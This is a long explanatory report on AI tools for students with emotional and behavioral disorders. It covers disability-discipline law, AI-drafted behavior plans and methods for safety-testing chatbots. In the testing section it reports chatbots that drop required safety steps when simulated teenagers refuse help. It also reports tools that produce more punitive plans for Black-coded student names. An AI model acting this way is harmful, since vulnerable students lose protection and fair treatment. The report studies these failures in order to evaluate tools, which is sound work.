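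Chat logs may also become evidence at the review. V.B. hit her teacher and said "that's what you get", which the school's team took as a sign of retaliation rather than the impulsiveness of ADHD. If Sam had typed to a chatbot that he was going to get a classmate back, a team might too quickly reach the same conclusion about him. Emotional disturbance can involve holding a grudge or misreading an accident as an attack, so even planned conduct can have a direct and substantial relationship to the disability. The log could also help Sam by showing that he had asked for a break four times before he lost his temper.

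### An outage followed by a 12-day removal

Suppose Sam's IEP includes a BIP that lets him ask for a break from writing by typing to an AI assistant on his laptop. The assistant recognizes the request, even if he types only "cant do this", and alerts an aide, who gives him a three-minute break. He makes about seven successful requests a week, and his threats have almost stopped. Then the vendor updates the software, and the break feature doesn't work for three weeks. Near the end of the third week, during a long essay, Sam threatens a classmate and shoves a desk into him, leaving a bruise. The principal removes Sam for 12 school days in a row.

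Twelve days is more than ten, so the school must hold a manifestation determination. A bruise is also well short of serious bodily injury, which generally means something like a substantial risk of death, extreme pain or lasting disfigurement. It is debatable, however, whether Sam's conduct was the direct result of a failure to implement the IEP, and no published decision appears to involve a software outage.

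His parents can start by pointing out that the BIP called for a working way to ask for breaks, and that he went without one for 15 school days. They can also explain how the failure led to the outburst. The plan worked because asking for a break was an easier way to get out of writing than making a threat, and the update removed that advantage. If the log shows that he typed three requests in the ten minutes before he shoved the desk, and nobody came, the connection is hard to deny. The district is responsible for providing what the IEP requires, even if it blames the vendor for the failure. If a contracted speech therapist stopped coming, the district would still owe the student speech therapy, and the same should apply to software.

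The district can answer that the IEP required breaks and the app was only one way to get them. If the aide noticed the outage on the first day, gave Sam a paper card to hold up and honored it every time, the district may not have failed to implement the plan at all. It can also argue that Sam's conduct was not the "direct" result of any such failure. Under the 1997 version of IDEA, a team could find that conduct was not a manifestation only if the school had provided the student's services and behavior strategies as the IEP required. Congress dropped that test in 2004 and required a closer causal link. The district could say that Sam had gone 13 or 14 school days without the feature and without an outburst, so something else must have provoked him, perhaps an insult from the boy he hit.

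The district might also argue that three weeks is too short to matter. Courts deciding whether a school has denied a student an appropriate education usually ask whether its departure from the IEP was material, meaning more than a minor discrepancy. A Florida case about Palm Beach County's schools depended on whether the school board had failed to "materially implement" an IEP (Florida Division of Administrative Hearings, *Final Order*). In a complaint to the Nevada Department of Education, a district argued that its lapse was a minor procedural violation because the student's overall grade had not suffered. The California hearing officer found that a delay of about 18 school days in processing a parent's consent was not a material failure.

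These cases help the district only to a limited extent, because the manifestation rule doesn't contain the word "material". The test is whether a failure caused this conduct, and a short failure can cause it. An 18-day delay in paperwork is also very different from 15 days without the one support that replaced a student's threats.

The family has the better argument if Sam was writing, his requests went unanswered and nobody gave him another way to ask. If he had a backup that worked, or the outburst happened at lunch and had nothing to do with schoolwork, the district's argument is stronger. The plan's wording could decide many cases between these extremes. For example, the plan could say, "Sam may request a break by app, card or speech, and staff will respond within two minutes." That wording protects Sam during an outage and gives the district a commitment it can meet without the vendor.

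Sam may not need to win this argument to return to class. His FBA describes threats during long writing tasks, so the team could well find that the outburst was directly and substantially related to his disability. Either finding returns him to class and requires the team to review his BIP. But if the team finds a failure to implement the IEP, the district must also take immediate steps to fix it, and without that finding Sam might return to class with the button still broken.

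If the team answers no to both questions, his parents can appeal. The hearing must take place within 20 school days of their filing and the decision within 10 school days after that, so Sam could finish his 12-day removal long before the ruling. A hearing officer could still decide that the removal was wrong, but it is better to avoid the mistake at the first meeting. The principal could also have avoided it earlier, since the rules let schools consider "any unique circumstances" before changing a placement. One example in the Education Department's 2006 commentary is the supports a student had before the incident.

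### Students without an IEP

Section 504 and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protect students whose impairment substantially limits a major life activity, such as learning or concentrating, even if they don't qualify for special education. Section 504 separately guarantees a free appropriate public education, and any student, with or without a disability, can have a BIP, as OSPI's *Supporting Students with Disabilities in Behavior Learning* points out.

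Suppose a girl with severe anxiety uses the same break assistant under a 504 plan, and the same update disables it. She has no IEP, so IDEA's test for failure to implement one doesn't apply, but the school must still provide the supports in her plan. Section 504 regulations also require the school to evaluate her before any significant change in placement, and federal officials have traditionally treated a removal of more than ten days in a row as such a change. In practice, the school would have to determine whether her disability caused the conduct, but it would have no specific duty to conduct an FBA afterwards.

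These laws also prohibit discrimination, which matters when a school uses a tool with some students and not others. A school would struggle to defend a rule that requires every student diagnosed with depression to wear a sensor, regardless of behavior, or one that bars all of them from the AI tutor their classmates use. These conclusions are inferences, but they follow closely from the principle that schools must judge students with disabilities as individuals.

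In *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that students who claim disability discrimination at school don't have to prove "bad faith or gross misjudgment", a higher bar that some courts had set only for education cases. Walsh (2025) calls it a major special education ruling. To win damages, families still usually have to show that the school was deliberately indifferent, meaning that it knew a student's rights were probably at risk and did nothing. A school might meet that test if it ignored three weeks of emails from a parent about a broken feature, but rarely if nobody had noticed the outage.

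The ADA also covers the software. Updated regulations require public schools' digital services to meet the WCAG 2.1 AA accessibility standard, according to Educating All Learners Alliance's *Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026). The standard covers features such as captions, color contrast and use without a mouse. It does not cover how a chatbot responds to a student's behavior, so a chatbot that fully meets the standard could still reward Sam's threats.

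A student with no plan can still claim IDEA's discipline protections if the school already had reason to think he had a disability. Three kinds of warning count: a parent's written concern that he needs special education, a parent's request for an evaluation, or a staff member's specific concerns about a pattern of behavior, raised directly with the special education director or another supervisor. An automated alert from monitoring software is not one of them. But if a counselor reads five alerts about a boy in a month and tells the supervisor she sees a pattern, the school probably has the knowledge the rule requires.

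## Should AI write behavior intervention plans?

The wording of a behavior intervention plan (BIP) can decide whether a school has met its legal duties to a student, and AI can now produce that wording in about a minute. AI can reasonably help staff write up a plan once they have worked out the function of the student's behavior. It shouldn't generate a plan from a short description, which rarely contains the information a good plan depends on. Many plans written by people also lack this information, so a fair comparison has to start with those plans.

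### How good are the plans that people write?

*Are We on Course Yet?* (Iovannone, Moore and colleagues, 2024) scored 135 functional behavioral assessments (FBAs) and 129 behavior intervention plans (BIPs) from 13 school districts in one southeastern state. It rated each type of document on its own nine items, giving 0 points for an item that was missing or barely mentioned, 1 for partial coverage and 2 for adequate coverage. Out of a possible 18 points, the FBAs averaged 9.30 and the BIPs 7.49.

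The BIPs were especially weak on items that affect what adults do every day.

| What the BIP should set out | Missing or minimal | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| How to teach a replacement behavior | 23% | 8% |
| How to reward the replacement | 35% | 5% |
| How adults will change their response to the problem behavior | 62% | 10% |
| How to track the student's progress | 25% | 10% |
| How to check that staff carry out the plan | 93% | 1% |

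The last item averaged 0.08 out of 2. Charlton, Rigby and colleagues (2023) point out in *Implementing Behavior Intervention Plans in Schools* that a plan works only if it is sound and staff follow it. Unless someone checks whether staff are following the plan, a team may conclude after three months that it has failed when hardly anyone has tried it.

Only 9% of the functional behavior assessments (FBAs) failed to name a valid function, such as escape or attention, but 44% recorded little or nothing about what happened after the behavior. Without that information, staff are largely guessing at the behavior's function.

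Seven of the districts had many restraint and seclusion incidents and sent in plans for students whom staff had often restrained or secluded. These plans averaged 6.55, compared with 8.02 for the other districts. Poor plans may lead to more restraint because they give staff few other options. These students may also have been harder to plan for, or the other districts, which volunteered their documents, may have sent better ones.

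The tool has no pass mark, although Iovannone and colleagues think that anything below 70% is probably inadequate. It scores documents and doesn't show whether students improved. The students had or were at risk of various disabilities, so the averages aren't specific to emotional and behavioral disorders (EBD). In an older study that the researchers summarize, Blood and Neel examined 15 FBAs for students with EBD in one district, and only one included a hypothesis about why the behavior occurred.

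Expertise makes a large difference. In another study they summarize, by Cook and colleagues, 65% of BIPs were adequate when the writers were staff chosen for their behavioral expertise and given six hours of training, compared with 11% when the writers were typical educators. An AI tool could therefore write better BIPs than many schools do now and still fall well short of good ones.

### How many teachers use AI for plans?

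Nobody appears to have counted how many BIPs staff write with AI. The closest figures cover IEPs and 504 plans. In a Center for Democracy and Technology survey, 57% of special education teachers used AI to help with these, up from 39% a year earlier (Michigan Public, 2026).

Most of these teachers did not use AI to write a full plan. About a third of the 275 special education teachers in the survey used it to find trends in a student's progress, and about a third used it to choose accommodations, K-12 Dive reports. Another use was drafting, with 21% using AI to write only the narrative part of a plan. The share who used it to write the full plan was 15%, nearly double the share a year earlier, according to Government Technology. Training has not kept up with this use. Only 22% of the teachers surveyed across all subjects had received any training or guidance on risks such as errors and bias,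 Blad reports.

AI is appealing because it can save time. In Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (September 2026), special education teacher Casey Celeste says a solid IEP could take her four to six hours, and that AI has cut this by more than half. "If I didn't use AI, I would not have weekends," she says. *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) describes a similar saving across a school district.

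### Different names, different plans

Common Sense Media's August 2025 assessment, *AI Teacher Assistants*, includes the best-known test of bias in AI-written behavior plans. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, the researchers used a MagicSchool tool and a Google Gemini tool that suggest behavior interventions. They ran one prompt, about an aggressive student who struggled with reading, 50 times with names that people tend to associate with white people and 50 times with names they tend to associate with Black people. Half the names in each set were male and half were female.

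The plans for students with Black-coded names were more punitive overall. Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to Annie's aggression but "immediate" responses to Lakeesha's. Kareem's plan had staff set clear expectations and teach replacement behaviors, but it didn't mention positive reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

These three examples alone would prove little, because an AI tool can produce different text each time, even for the same name. According to *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programs, thought the individual plans for Black-coded names looked "pretty good" until he compared the two full sets.

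Suppose a tool recommends positive reinforcement in 80% of plans for white-coded names and 60% of plans for Black-coded names. A teacher whose plan for a student named Lakeesha leaves it out has no reason to suspect bias, since one in five plans for white-coded names leaves it out too. If she generated ten plans for each group of names, she would expect about eight and six to include it, a gap that chance often produces. With 50 for each group, she would expect about 40 and 30, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20. No teacher writes 100 plans for the same student, so teachers are very unlikely to notice this kind of bias in ordinary use.

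Both companies said they could not replicate the findings. Google still turned off a shortcut in Google Classroom that prompted teachers to "Generate behavior intervention strategies", so it could do more testing. MagicSchool said it warns users about bias and tells them not to enter students' names. In the statements quoted by Chalkbeat and Prothero, neither company said how many plans it had generated. A company that compared only a few could easily have missed a real difference. It might also have tested a newer version or judged the wording differently. Nobody appears to have published an independent retest of either tool since.

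*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) reports larger differences in an independent test of another product, the IEP assistant in Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tool. In July 2024, Hardy described to it a third grader who was "struggling in class" and "good at sports", changing only the stated race and a few blank spaces. He then compared 69 plans.

| Included in the plan | Black student | Hispanic student | White student |
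|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching by the teacher | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring by someone else | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Consistent routines | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Short-term behavioral goals | 68% | 61% | 24% |
| Reinforcement of positive behavior | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Routines and behavioral goals can be useful, especially for students with EBD. But race was the only thing in the description that could explain why the white student usually got extra teaching and the Black student usually got help with behavior. The test was artificial, since Hardy typed the race into the box meant for a disability and deliberately made the rest of the description poor. The plans also came from nearly identical prompts, so the results are less certain than if they had come from 69 separate cases.

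Studies of racial bias in how models respond to names in other tasks have had mixed results. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found that 18 of 19 models rated texts as more aggressive when the texts contained names associated with Black people. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) also found racial bias when six models chose between names to complete sentences, but it was weaker than bias by gender, age or a name's popularity. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), four small models rated patients' pain almost identically whatever the name. Bias evidently depends on the task and the model, so a school can infer little about behavior plans from a good result on pain ratings.

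Leaving out the student's name is still sensible, because the name gives no information about the function of the behavior. Other clues may remain, since a pasted incident report may include the student's race or quote how he speaks.

### What blind comparisons show

Some studies have tested whether professionals prefer human or AI-written text when they don't know which is which. Behaviorist Book Club summarizes one by Peck and colleagues, in which 51 behavior analysts compared answers from ChatGPT-4 and a clinical team to questions about behavior analysis. The summary classes the finding as positive. But the analysts judged only text and had no student to observe, and answering a general question well is much easier than working out why a particular student threatens people.

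In 2025, Waterfield and colleagues gave 56 experienced special education teachers a student's profile and asked them to write IEP goals, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Edutopia reports no statistically significant difference in quality across six dimensions, including clarity and measurability. This makes a large drop in quality unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the goals were equally good. A randomized trial, *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism*, found that ChatGPT could help teachers write goals.

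These results support using AI to turn known facts into clear goals. They don't show that AI can write a BIP from scratch, because somebody had already done the assessment, and the teachers in Waterfield's study started with a profile of the student's disability, past performance and needs.

Similarity to an expert's plan is a limited test of an AI-generated plan. *Personalized-ABA* reports that AI-generated treatment plans had an average similarity of 0.915 to plans that behavior analysts wrote. But two plans for Sam could be just as similar and differ in one sentence, about whether he goes to the office or back to his essay after a threat, and that difference could decide whether the plan works.

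### A polished plan can reward the behavior

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a behavior plan for Sam, a 12-year-old who threatens classmates and tears up his work. The chatbot produces two tidy pages with measurable goals and calming strategies. Under the plan, if Sam makes a threat, staff will calmly escort him to the office, where he will stay until he feels ready to return.

The line gets Sam out of writing, so staff who follow the plan will reward his threats more consistently than they did without a plan. Many teachers would still approve the line, which sounds humane.

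The same line could help a boy who makes threats to get a laugh, because it takes away his audience. The teacher's prompt fits both boys, so it doesn't give any model enough information to identify which one she teaches. A better model could flag the gap and request details about what happens before and after the threats. Even with more context, the best model in the TutorCaseBench test found a suitable long-term approach less than half the time.

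*An Analysis of Selected Aspects of Functional Behavioral Assessments* (Katsiyannis, Griffith and colleagues) examined plans for 304 students in one district and found that overall quality was strongly associated with the function of behavior and with whether the strategies matched it. Schools often skip this step even without AI. *Quality of Behavior Intervention Plans Developed in Schools* (Hinant, 2018) notes that schools' plans are often poor and often not based on a functional behavioral assessment.

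AI makes the omission harder to see. If a rushed teacher leaves the box for "function" blank, the school psychologist will notice. A chatbot may instead fill it with "Sam's behavior appears to serve an attention-seeking function", which reads the same whether someone observed Sam for three weeks or not at all. Torney told Prothero that AI tools can produce "misleadingly polished" IEPs, and the same is true of behavior intervention plans. If AI also writes the FBA summary, both documents could score well on a checklist like the one Iovannone and colleagues used, because the checklist can't show whether the observations took place.

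The Common Sense Media test has the same problem. Its prompt described the student's aggression and reading difficulty but not what the student gained from the aggression. Annie's plan may have been kinder than Kareem's, but neither could be based on the function of the behavior. A lack of facts may also increase bias, because the student's name then makes up more of the information the model has. Nobody appears to have tested whether adding observation data reduces the difference between the plans.

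### Drafting from verified data

Now suppose the school psychologist has records of 14 threats by Sam, 12 of them during long writing tasks, and has confirmed that he rarely threatens anyone when the task is short. The team has agreed on shorter tasks, break requests and what staff will do after a threat. She removes Sam's name and gives these facts and decisions to an AI tool. She asks it to put them into the district's format, cite the record that supports each factual statement, and leave a blank where information is missing.

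The tool could still introduce errors into the draft, such as changing "12 of 14" to "always" or adding a visit to the office because many behavior plans include one. She can catch these errors by comparing the draft with her notes, but she would have nothing to compare with a plan generated from one sentence.

AI could also help with the parts that people most often leave out. It could turn the finished plan into a half-page summary for a substitute teacher, or into a five-item checklist for an observer, with questions such as whether staff offered the break card and whether they granted the break within two minutes. The checklist would address the item that 93% of the BIPs in Iovannone's study missed, provided somebody uses it in the classroom.

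Better data creates a privacy risk. K-12 Dive warns that a chatbot company can collect and probably store whatever staff type into it. Removing Sam's name may not hide who he is if the notes describe a memorable incident at a small school. The psychologist should use a tool that her district has approved and leave out details that the plan doesn't need.

Some authorities go further and would keep AI out of these documents. Common Sense Media (2025) advises against using it for IEPs or behavior plans because the tools lack the comprehensive data required. Blad reports that, under Georgia's guidance, educators should not use AI for "high stakes" purposes such as IEPs, partly because parents may feel that the plan has little to do with their child. The objection about data is decisive when staff give the tool only a short prompt, but much weaker when they have already gathered the evidence and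 made the decisions.

The stronger argument for a ban is that a tool that can draft a BIP from FBA data will also draft one from a single sentence. A tired teacher with a plan due tomorrow may type that sentence, intending to check the result. Cook's figures suggest that the typical educators who need the most help writing BIPs would also be the least able to spot a bad one. A district could reduce this risk by blocking the tool from drafting a BIP until someone has entered the FBA data, although staff could still use an ordinary chatbot.

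No published study appears to have compared how students fared under BIPs that AI drafted from real FBA data and under BIPs that staff wrote alone. Much may depend on how schools use the time saved. Sam's next plan will probably be better if the psychologist spends two of those hours watching him write, but if the district gives her ten more students instead, she will have less time to find out why any of them behave as they do.

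## How should a tool be tested before and during use with these students?

No standard procedure exists for testing an AI tool with students who have EBD, but most of the methods needed for one are already in use. AI researchers run thousands of simulated conversations with chatbots, and special educators have long had ways to find out whether an intervention changes one student's behavior. A school or vendor could run the simulations first and then test the tool with individual students, so that software that fails in simulation never reaches a student.

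| Step | What it can show | What it can't show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted and simulated conversations | Whether the software gives dangerous replies or rewards threats | How a real student reacts | Common for child safety in general, a proposal for EBD |
| Review by specialists, former students and parents | Whether the scripts are realistic and the replies suit these students | Whether behavior improves | Some benchmarks use clinicians; adding former students and parents is a proposal |
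| Single-case trials with adults present | Whether the tool changes a particular student's behavior | Rare harms | Established for behavior interventions, a proposal for chatbots |
| Stopping rules and retesting | Whether the tool is still safe enough to use | Harms that nobody records | Stopping rules are established in medical trials; retesting by schools is a proposal |

### Scripts before students

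Suppose a district is considering a chatbot that helps with writing and passes on requests for a break. A tester writes conversations in which a student refuses to work, insults the chatbot or threatens a classmate, and varies four things:

- the function of the behavior, such as escape or attention
- the stage of escalation, from early agitation to recovery
- the length, from three messages to 60
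- the student's name

Four functions, four stages, two lengths and four names make 128 combinations. Because replies vary, the tester might run each combination ten times, for 1,280 conversations.

Function, meaning what the student gets from a behavior, is the hardest of these to script because a threat reads the same whatever the student wants from it. If the product can read a student's behavior plan, the tester can put the function there. If it can't, no reply will suit every student, and a reasonable pass mark is that a threat gets the student nothing extra. To check this, the tester asks for the essay with a threat in one copy of a conversation and politely in another, then compares how long and warm the replies are and whether the chatbot writes the essay. It may write the essay in both. Axios reports that Google's AI Mode fully completed homework assignments from Common Sense Media's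 researchers.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method. Twelve clinicians helped develop 106 scenarios and the scoring criteria, and an AI model played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. At certain points, such as when a chatbot suggested telling a parent, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently, with the teenager accepting the suggestion in one and refusing it in another.

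The chatbots became less safe when the teenager resisted help or limits. When the teenager turned down outside help, failures to avoid emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points. When the teenager pushed back against a limit, failures rose by 11.8 points on mental health diagnosis and 11.9 points on substance misuse. Some models save a record of their reasoning before they reply. In records that included a risk but left out a required safety step, the stated reason was almost always that the teenager had refused help. Students with EBD often refuse help, so a test with an agreeable student would miss failures they are likely to encounter.

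These increases apply to chatbots with no added instructions. When the researchers added a prompt saying that the user was a teenager and setting out safety rules, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. The chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where those signs appeared. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any copy, so the overall rates are not the percentage of conversations that went wrong.

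An AI model graded all these conversations. It matched the clinicians' majority view on 91% of the items in a sample, but for most items the only question was whether a criterion applied. Where one did apply, agreement was 0.66, with 1 being perfect and 0 being chance. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a smaller test of teenage mental health scenarios, in which an AI grader agreed exactly with experts on 77% of 30 items. A school that uses an AI grader should therefore have a person read every crisis reply the grader marks as failing and a random sample of those it passes.

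### Simulated students are too cooperative

Developers train AI models to be helpful, and this affects how the models play students. For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (2025), Martynova, Macina and colleagues interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored simulated sixth graders in math. Ten found the simulated students attentive, and eight noticed little emotion. One said that no simulated student ever reacted with "Forget it. I can't do it. I give up." The simulated students produced 68% of the words in their conversations, compared with 12% to 34% for real students in comparable datasets.

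Those teachers had worked with GPT-3.5, an outdated model, but later models also had trouble simulating students. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with real middle school students' replies at the same point in a math tutoring chat. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini made the same mistake at most about 3% of the time, unless they were given a summary of that student's behavior beforehand. Smaller models trained on real conversations sounded much more like students but matched their mistakes only 5% to 8% of the time. The study didn't measure emotion, which matters more for students with EBD than algebra errors do.

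Tutors who practiced with simulated disengaged students in *TutorUp* (2025) called them "too smart", and counselors who practiced with simulated patients in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) similarly wanted them to resist more. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a newer attempt to train simulators but still treats their validity as an open question.

A difficult persona can also fade during a conversation. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told AI models to play students with different levels of ADHD-related behavior. After nine turns of open conversation, the simulated students with the strongest symptoms still described themselves the same way on a questionnaire, but the symptoms visible in their writing had fallen by 4 points on a 36-point scale. The conversation may have moved on to topics where symptoms didn't show. When fixed questions kept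 returning to lessons, group work and homework, the drop was only 0.1 points. A tester who wants a simulated student to be defiant at message 50 should therefore script that message rather than rely on the persona to produce it.

Clinicians rated the simulated teenager in SAFE-Teen "very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. But no teenagers checked its messages, and a message can sound like a teenager wrote it even if a real one would have left the conversation by then.

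Because of this bias, failures in simulation are more informative than passes. A chatbot that rewards threats from a simulated student who is too polite will probably do the same with Sam, but one that handles the simulated student well may still fail with him.

### Can a school rely on published safety scores?

A school without time to run 1,280 test conversations may look for a published benchmark instead. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tests whether models refuse unsafe requests from children, *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers ages 0 to 18, and *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) uses prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers. According to Mock and colleagues, MinorBench and SproutBench don't score full conversations, so they can't detect a chatbot that complies with an unsafe request only on the sixth attempt.

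*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, 2026) reports failure rates from 2% to 58% among seven leading models. *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (Herlin, 2026) reports that the average model failed nearly half of the scenarios in KORA, another benchmark. The two tests use different scenarios and standards, so schools can't compare scores between them.

The same model can also perform well or badly depending on what it is told about the user. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Telling the models the child's age raised their scores by an average of 1.67 points on a five-point scale. The paper also examined 65 replies to children whom a parent or relative might be harming. About a quarter recommended going to a parent or family member without excluding the one who might be responsible. This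 situation belongs in any school's test scripts, because some students are afraid of someone at home.

Most benchmarks test a model on its own, while students use a finished product with its own hidden instructions. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) makes this criticism of mental health benchmarks and adds that companion products aim to keep users engaged. KORA has begun testing finished apps, with four conversations for each of 26 risks. Testing the finished app is more realistic, but even if all four conversations about a risk went well, the true failure rate for that risk could plausibly be as high as 53%.

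None of these benchmarks gives a separate score for students with EBD. *TutorCaseBench* is closer to their difficulties, but its dialogues end after six turns. A very bad score is a good reason to reject a tool, but even after a good score, the school still needs to test the product it is buying with the settings its students will use.

### Specialists, former students and parents

The next step is to show the scripts and replies to people who know these students. A behavior specialist can spot a kind reply that lets a student avoid work. A former student may notice that "Would you like to talk to a trusted adult?" sounds like the start of a suspension. He may also know how to get the chatbot to write an essay. Parents can raise situations that staff never see, such as an argument at midnight over closing the laptop.

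The reviewers should score replies separately before they discuss them, so that the specialist's opinion doesn't influence the others. They should also see replies to threats and to polite requests in mixed order, without labels. Disagreements are worth recording, since a reply that a specialist considers suitably brief may feel cold to someone who has been in that student's position. Former students who serve as reviewers should be adults, be paid, and be free to skip any conversation that resembles something that happened to them.

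Reviewers can reject a bad reply, but their approval doesn't show that a tool works. In the Czech study of classroom plans, even education experts often predicted the outcome wrongly.

### Trials one student at a time

When the tool reaches real students, an adult should sit close enough to see the screen and end the session. Parents should give consent, and students should be able to refuse. The adult's presence will affect the results, because a student may behave better with someone beside him and the adult will step in before some problems develop. Staff can therefore move farther away in stages if the early sessions go well. The usual aide should run most sessions, because schools won't have researchers in the room after testing ends, and a review of AI for students with disabilities by Park and colleagues found the largest effects when researchers delivered the program.

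Comparing the average results of two groups works poorly when the students are few and differ widely. If a tool helped six students and made four worse, the average could still show a modest improvement. Special education researchers often use single-case designs instead, which compare each student's behavior with and without the intervention. According to *Single-Case Design Research in Special Education*, researchers have used these designs widely for more than 50 years.

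Every design starts with a baseline, a period in which observers count the behavior before the intervention begins. In a reversal design, described in HHS Office of Population Affairs' *Using Single-Case Designs to Build Evidence*, researchers then introduce and remove the intervention several times. The usual form is ABAB, where A is a period without the intervention and B is a period with it. In a multiple baseline design, several students begin the intervention at different times, and nobody has to stop using it.

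One improvement proves little, because Sam might have changed seats or started a new medication that week. The standards that Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues (2010) set out in *Single-Case Designs Technical Documentation* therefore depend on repetition. An earlier guide from the What Works Clearinghouse gives the rule:

- Strong evidence: at least three demonstrations of an effect, and no attempt that shows no effect
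- Moderate evidence: at least three demonstrations, but also at least one attempt that shows no effect
- No evidence: fewer than three demonstrations

If each change had a 1 in 5 chance of happening by coincidence, and the changes were independent, the chance of all three happening by coincidence would be 1 in 125. The clearinghouse has since revised its procedures, but its *Procedures and Standards Handbook, Version 5.0* (2022) still has a chapter on single-case studies.

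### A four-week trial for Sam

Suppose Sam can already hold up a card to ask for a break from writing. The school wants to know whether adding a chatbot that recognizes typed requests and alerts his aide helps. In the A weeks he has only the card, and in the B weeks he has both. Every day he gets a writing task of about the same length, and the way the aide responds to requests and to threats doesn't change from week to week.

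The aide counts threats and polite requests, whether Sam speaks, types or uses the card. A second adult counts independently at least one day a week to check that the two adults agree on what a threat is. These results are invented.

| Week | Threats each day | Total threats | Polite requests each day | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: card only (A) | 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 | 15 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
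| 2: card and chatbot (B) | 2, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 3 | 15 |
| 3: card only (A) | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 12 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 |
| 4: card and chatbot (B) | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 3, 3, 4, 3, 4 | 17 |

Threats fell when Sam started using the chatbot, rose when that stopped, and fell again when it resumed. Under the clearinghouse's rule, these three demonstrations would be strong evidence that the chatbot helped Sam, but they wouldn't show that it would help anyone else.

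Threats and requests together totaled 18 to 20 every week, so Sam wanted to get out of writing roughly as often as before and had only changed how he asked. The school would still need to find out why he avoids writing and whether he now writes more.

Five days in each phase is a compromise, because a longer baseline shows a student's usual behavior more clearly but also delays help. Version 4.0 of the clearinghouse's standards expected at least five measurements per phase for its top rating. The CEC Division for Research (2021), which represents special education researchers, objected that such requirements had unintentionally harmed research. If Sam's threats were already falling in week 1, the school should wait before adding the chatbot, because they might have kept falling without it.

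The trial could also fail if Sam learned to ask politely in week 2 and kept doing so with the card in week 3, because his threats would stay low and the school would have only one demonstration of the chatbot's effect. A multiple baseline design would work better in this case. Three students could start using the chatbot after one, two and three weeks, respectively. If each student's threats dropped only after he started, the school would have its three demonstrations.

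*Implementation of the Prevent-Teach-Reinforce Model for Elementary School Students* (Ford, Blair and colleagues, 2024) used this design to test behavior plans, without AI, for three boys aged 6 to 8. None had an EBD label, but all were disruptive enough to be at higher risk of one. Observers timed disruptive and on-task behavior in 30-minute sessions, and teachers rated the same behavior on a five-point scale. All three boys improved in the lesson the plan targeted and in a second lesson. A chatbot trial could use most of this method.

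### When taking the tool away would be wrong

In Sam's trial the card works every week, so he never loses his only way to ask for a break. Removing a tool would be much harder to justify in these situations:

- The student hurt himself or others badly before the tool arrived, and staff expect this to return without it.
- The tool is his main way to communicate.
- He has become attached to the chatbot and may be distressed by losing it.
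- His IEP requires the tool, so the school can't suspend it for the sake of an experiment.

A school can avoid the last problem by running the trial before the IEP team writes the tool into the plan. In the other cases, a multiple baseline design is usually better. Crisis help must stay available in every phase of any design.

Never withdrawing a tool can also harm students. A student could spend two years with a chatbot that does nothing for him because everyone assumes he would be worse off without it.

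### What 40 uneventful students leave open

Single-case trials can detect changes in behavior that happens every day, but they are almost useless for detecting rare disasters. Suppose 40 students use a chatbot for a term and none of them has a severe event, such as a suicide attempt that the chatbot encouraged. To find the highest risk that is still plausible, we look for the rate *p* at which 40 clean results in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

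(1 − p)^40 = 0.05

If a trial of 40 students has no severe events, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is about 7.2%, so the trial can't rule out severe harm to as many as one student in 14. Dividing 3 by the number of students gives a quick estimate of this limit, in this case 7.5%. If the true risk were 1%, a trial of this size would have no severe events about two-thirds of the time. To bring the upper limit down to one in 1,000, the school would need about 3,000 students without an event.

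Simulations can provide more test cases. After 300 simulated crises without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. But this assumes that the 300 crises are independent and resemble real ones. If they are ten scripts with small changes in wording, they may provide little more information than ten crises.

Even a 1% failure rate can matter when many students use a tool. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* suggests multiplying the failure rate by how often the tested situation arises. If 100 students each have 20 conversations a month with a chatbot and 1% of those conversations involve a crisis, there will be 20 crisis conversations a month. At a 1% failure rate, the chatbot would mishandle about two in a ten-month school year. The risk of such failures is the strongest reason to have a person ready to take over, however well the tests go.

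### What to count besides satisfaction

Dayton's evaluator tried to determine whether the chatbot Jordan worked, but could measure only "perception." Schools can evaluate a tool better by choosing a few outcomes before the trial starts.

| Outcome | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outbursts | Threats, thrown objects and other agreed behaviors per hour of class | The total falls if the student is out of the room |
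| Restraint and seclusion | Every incident and how long it lasted | They may be too rare for a short trial to show a change |
| Time in class | Minutes in the lesson and minutes spent working | A student can sit quietly while a chatbot does the work |
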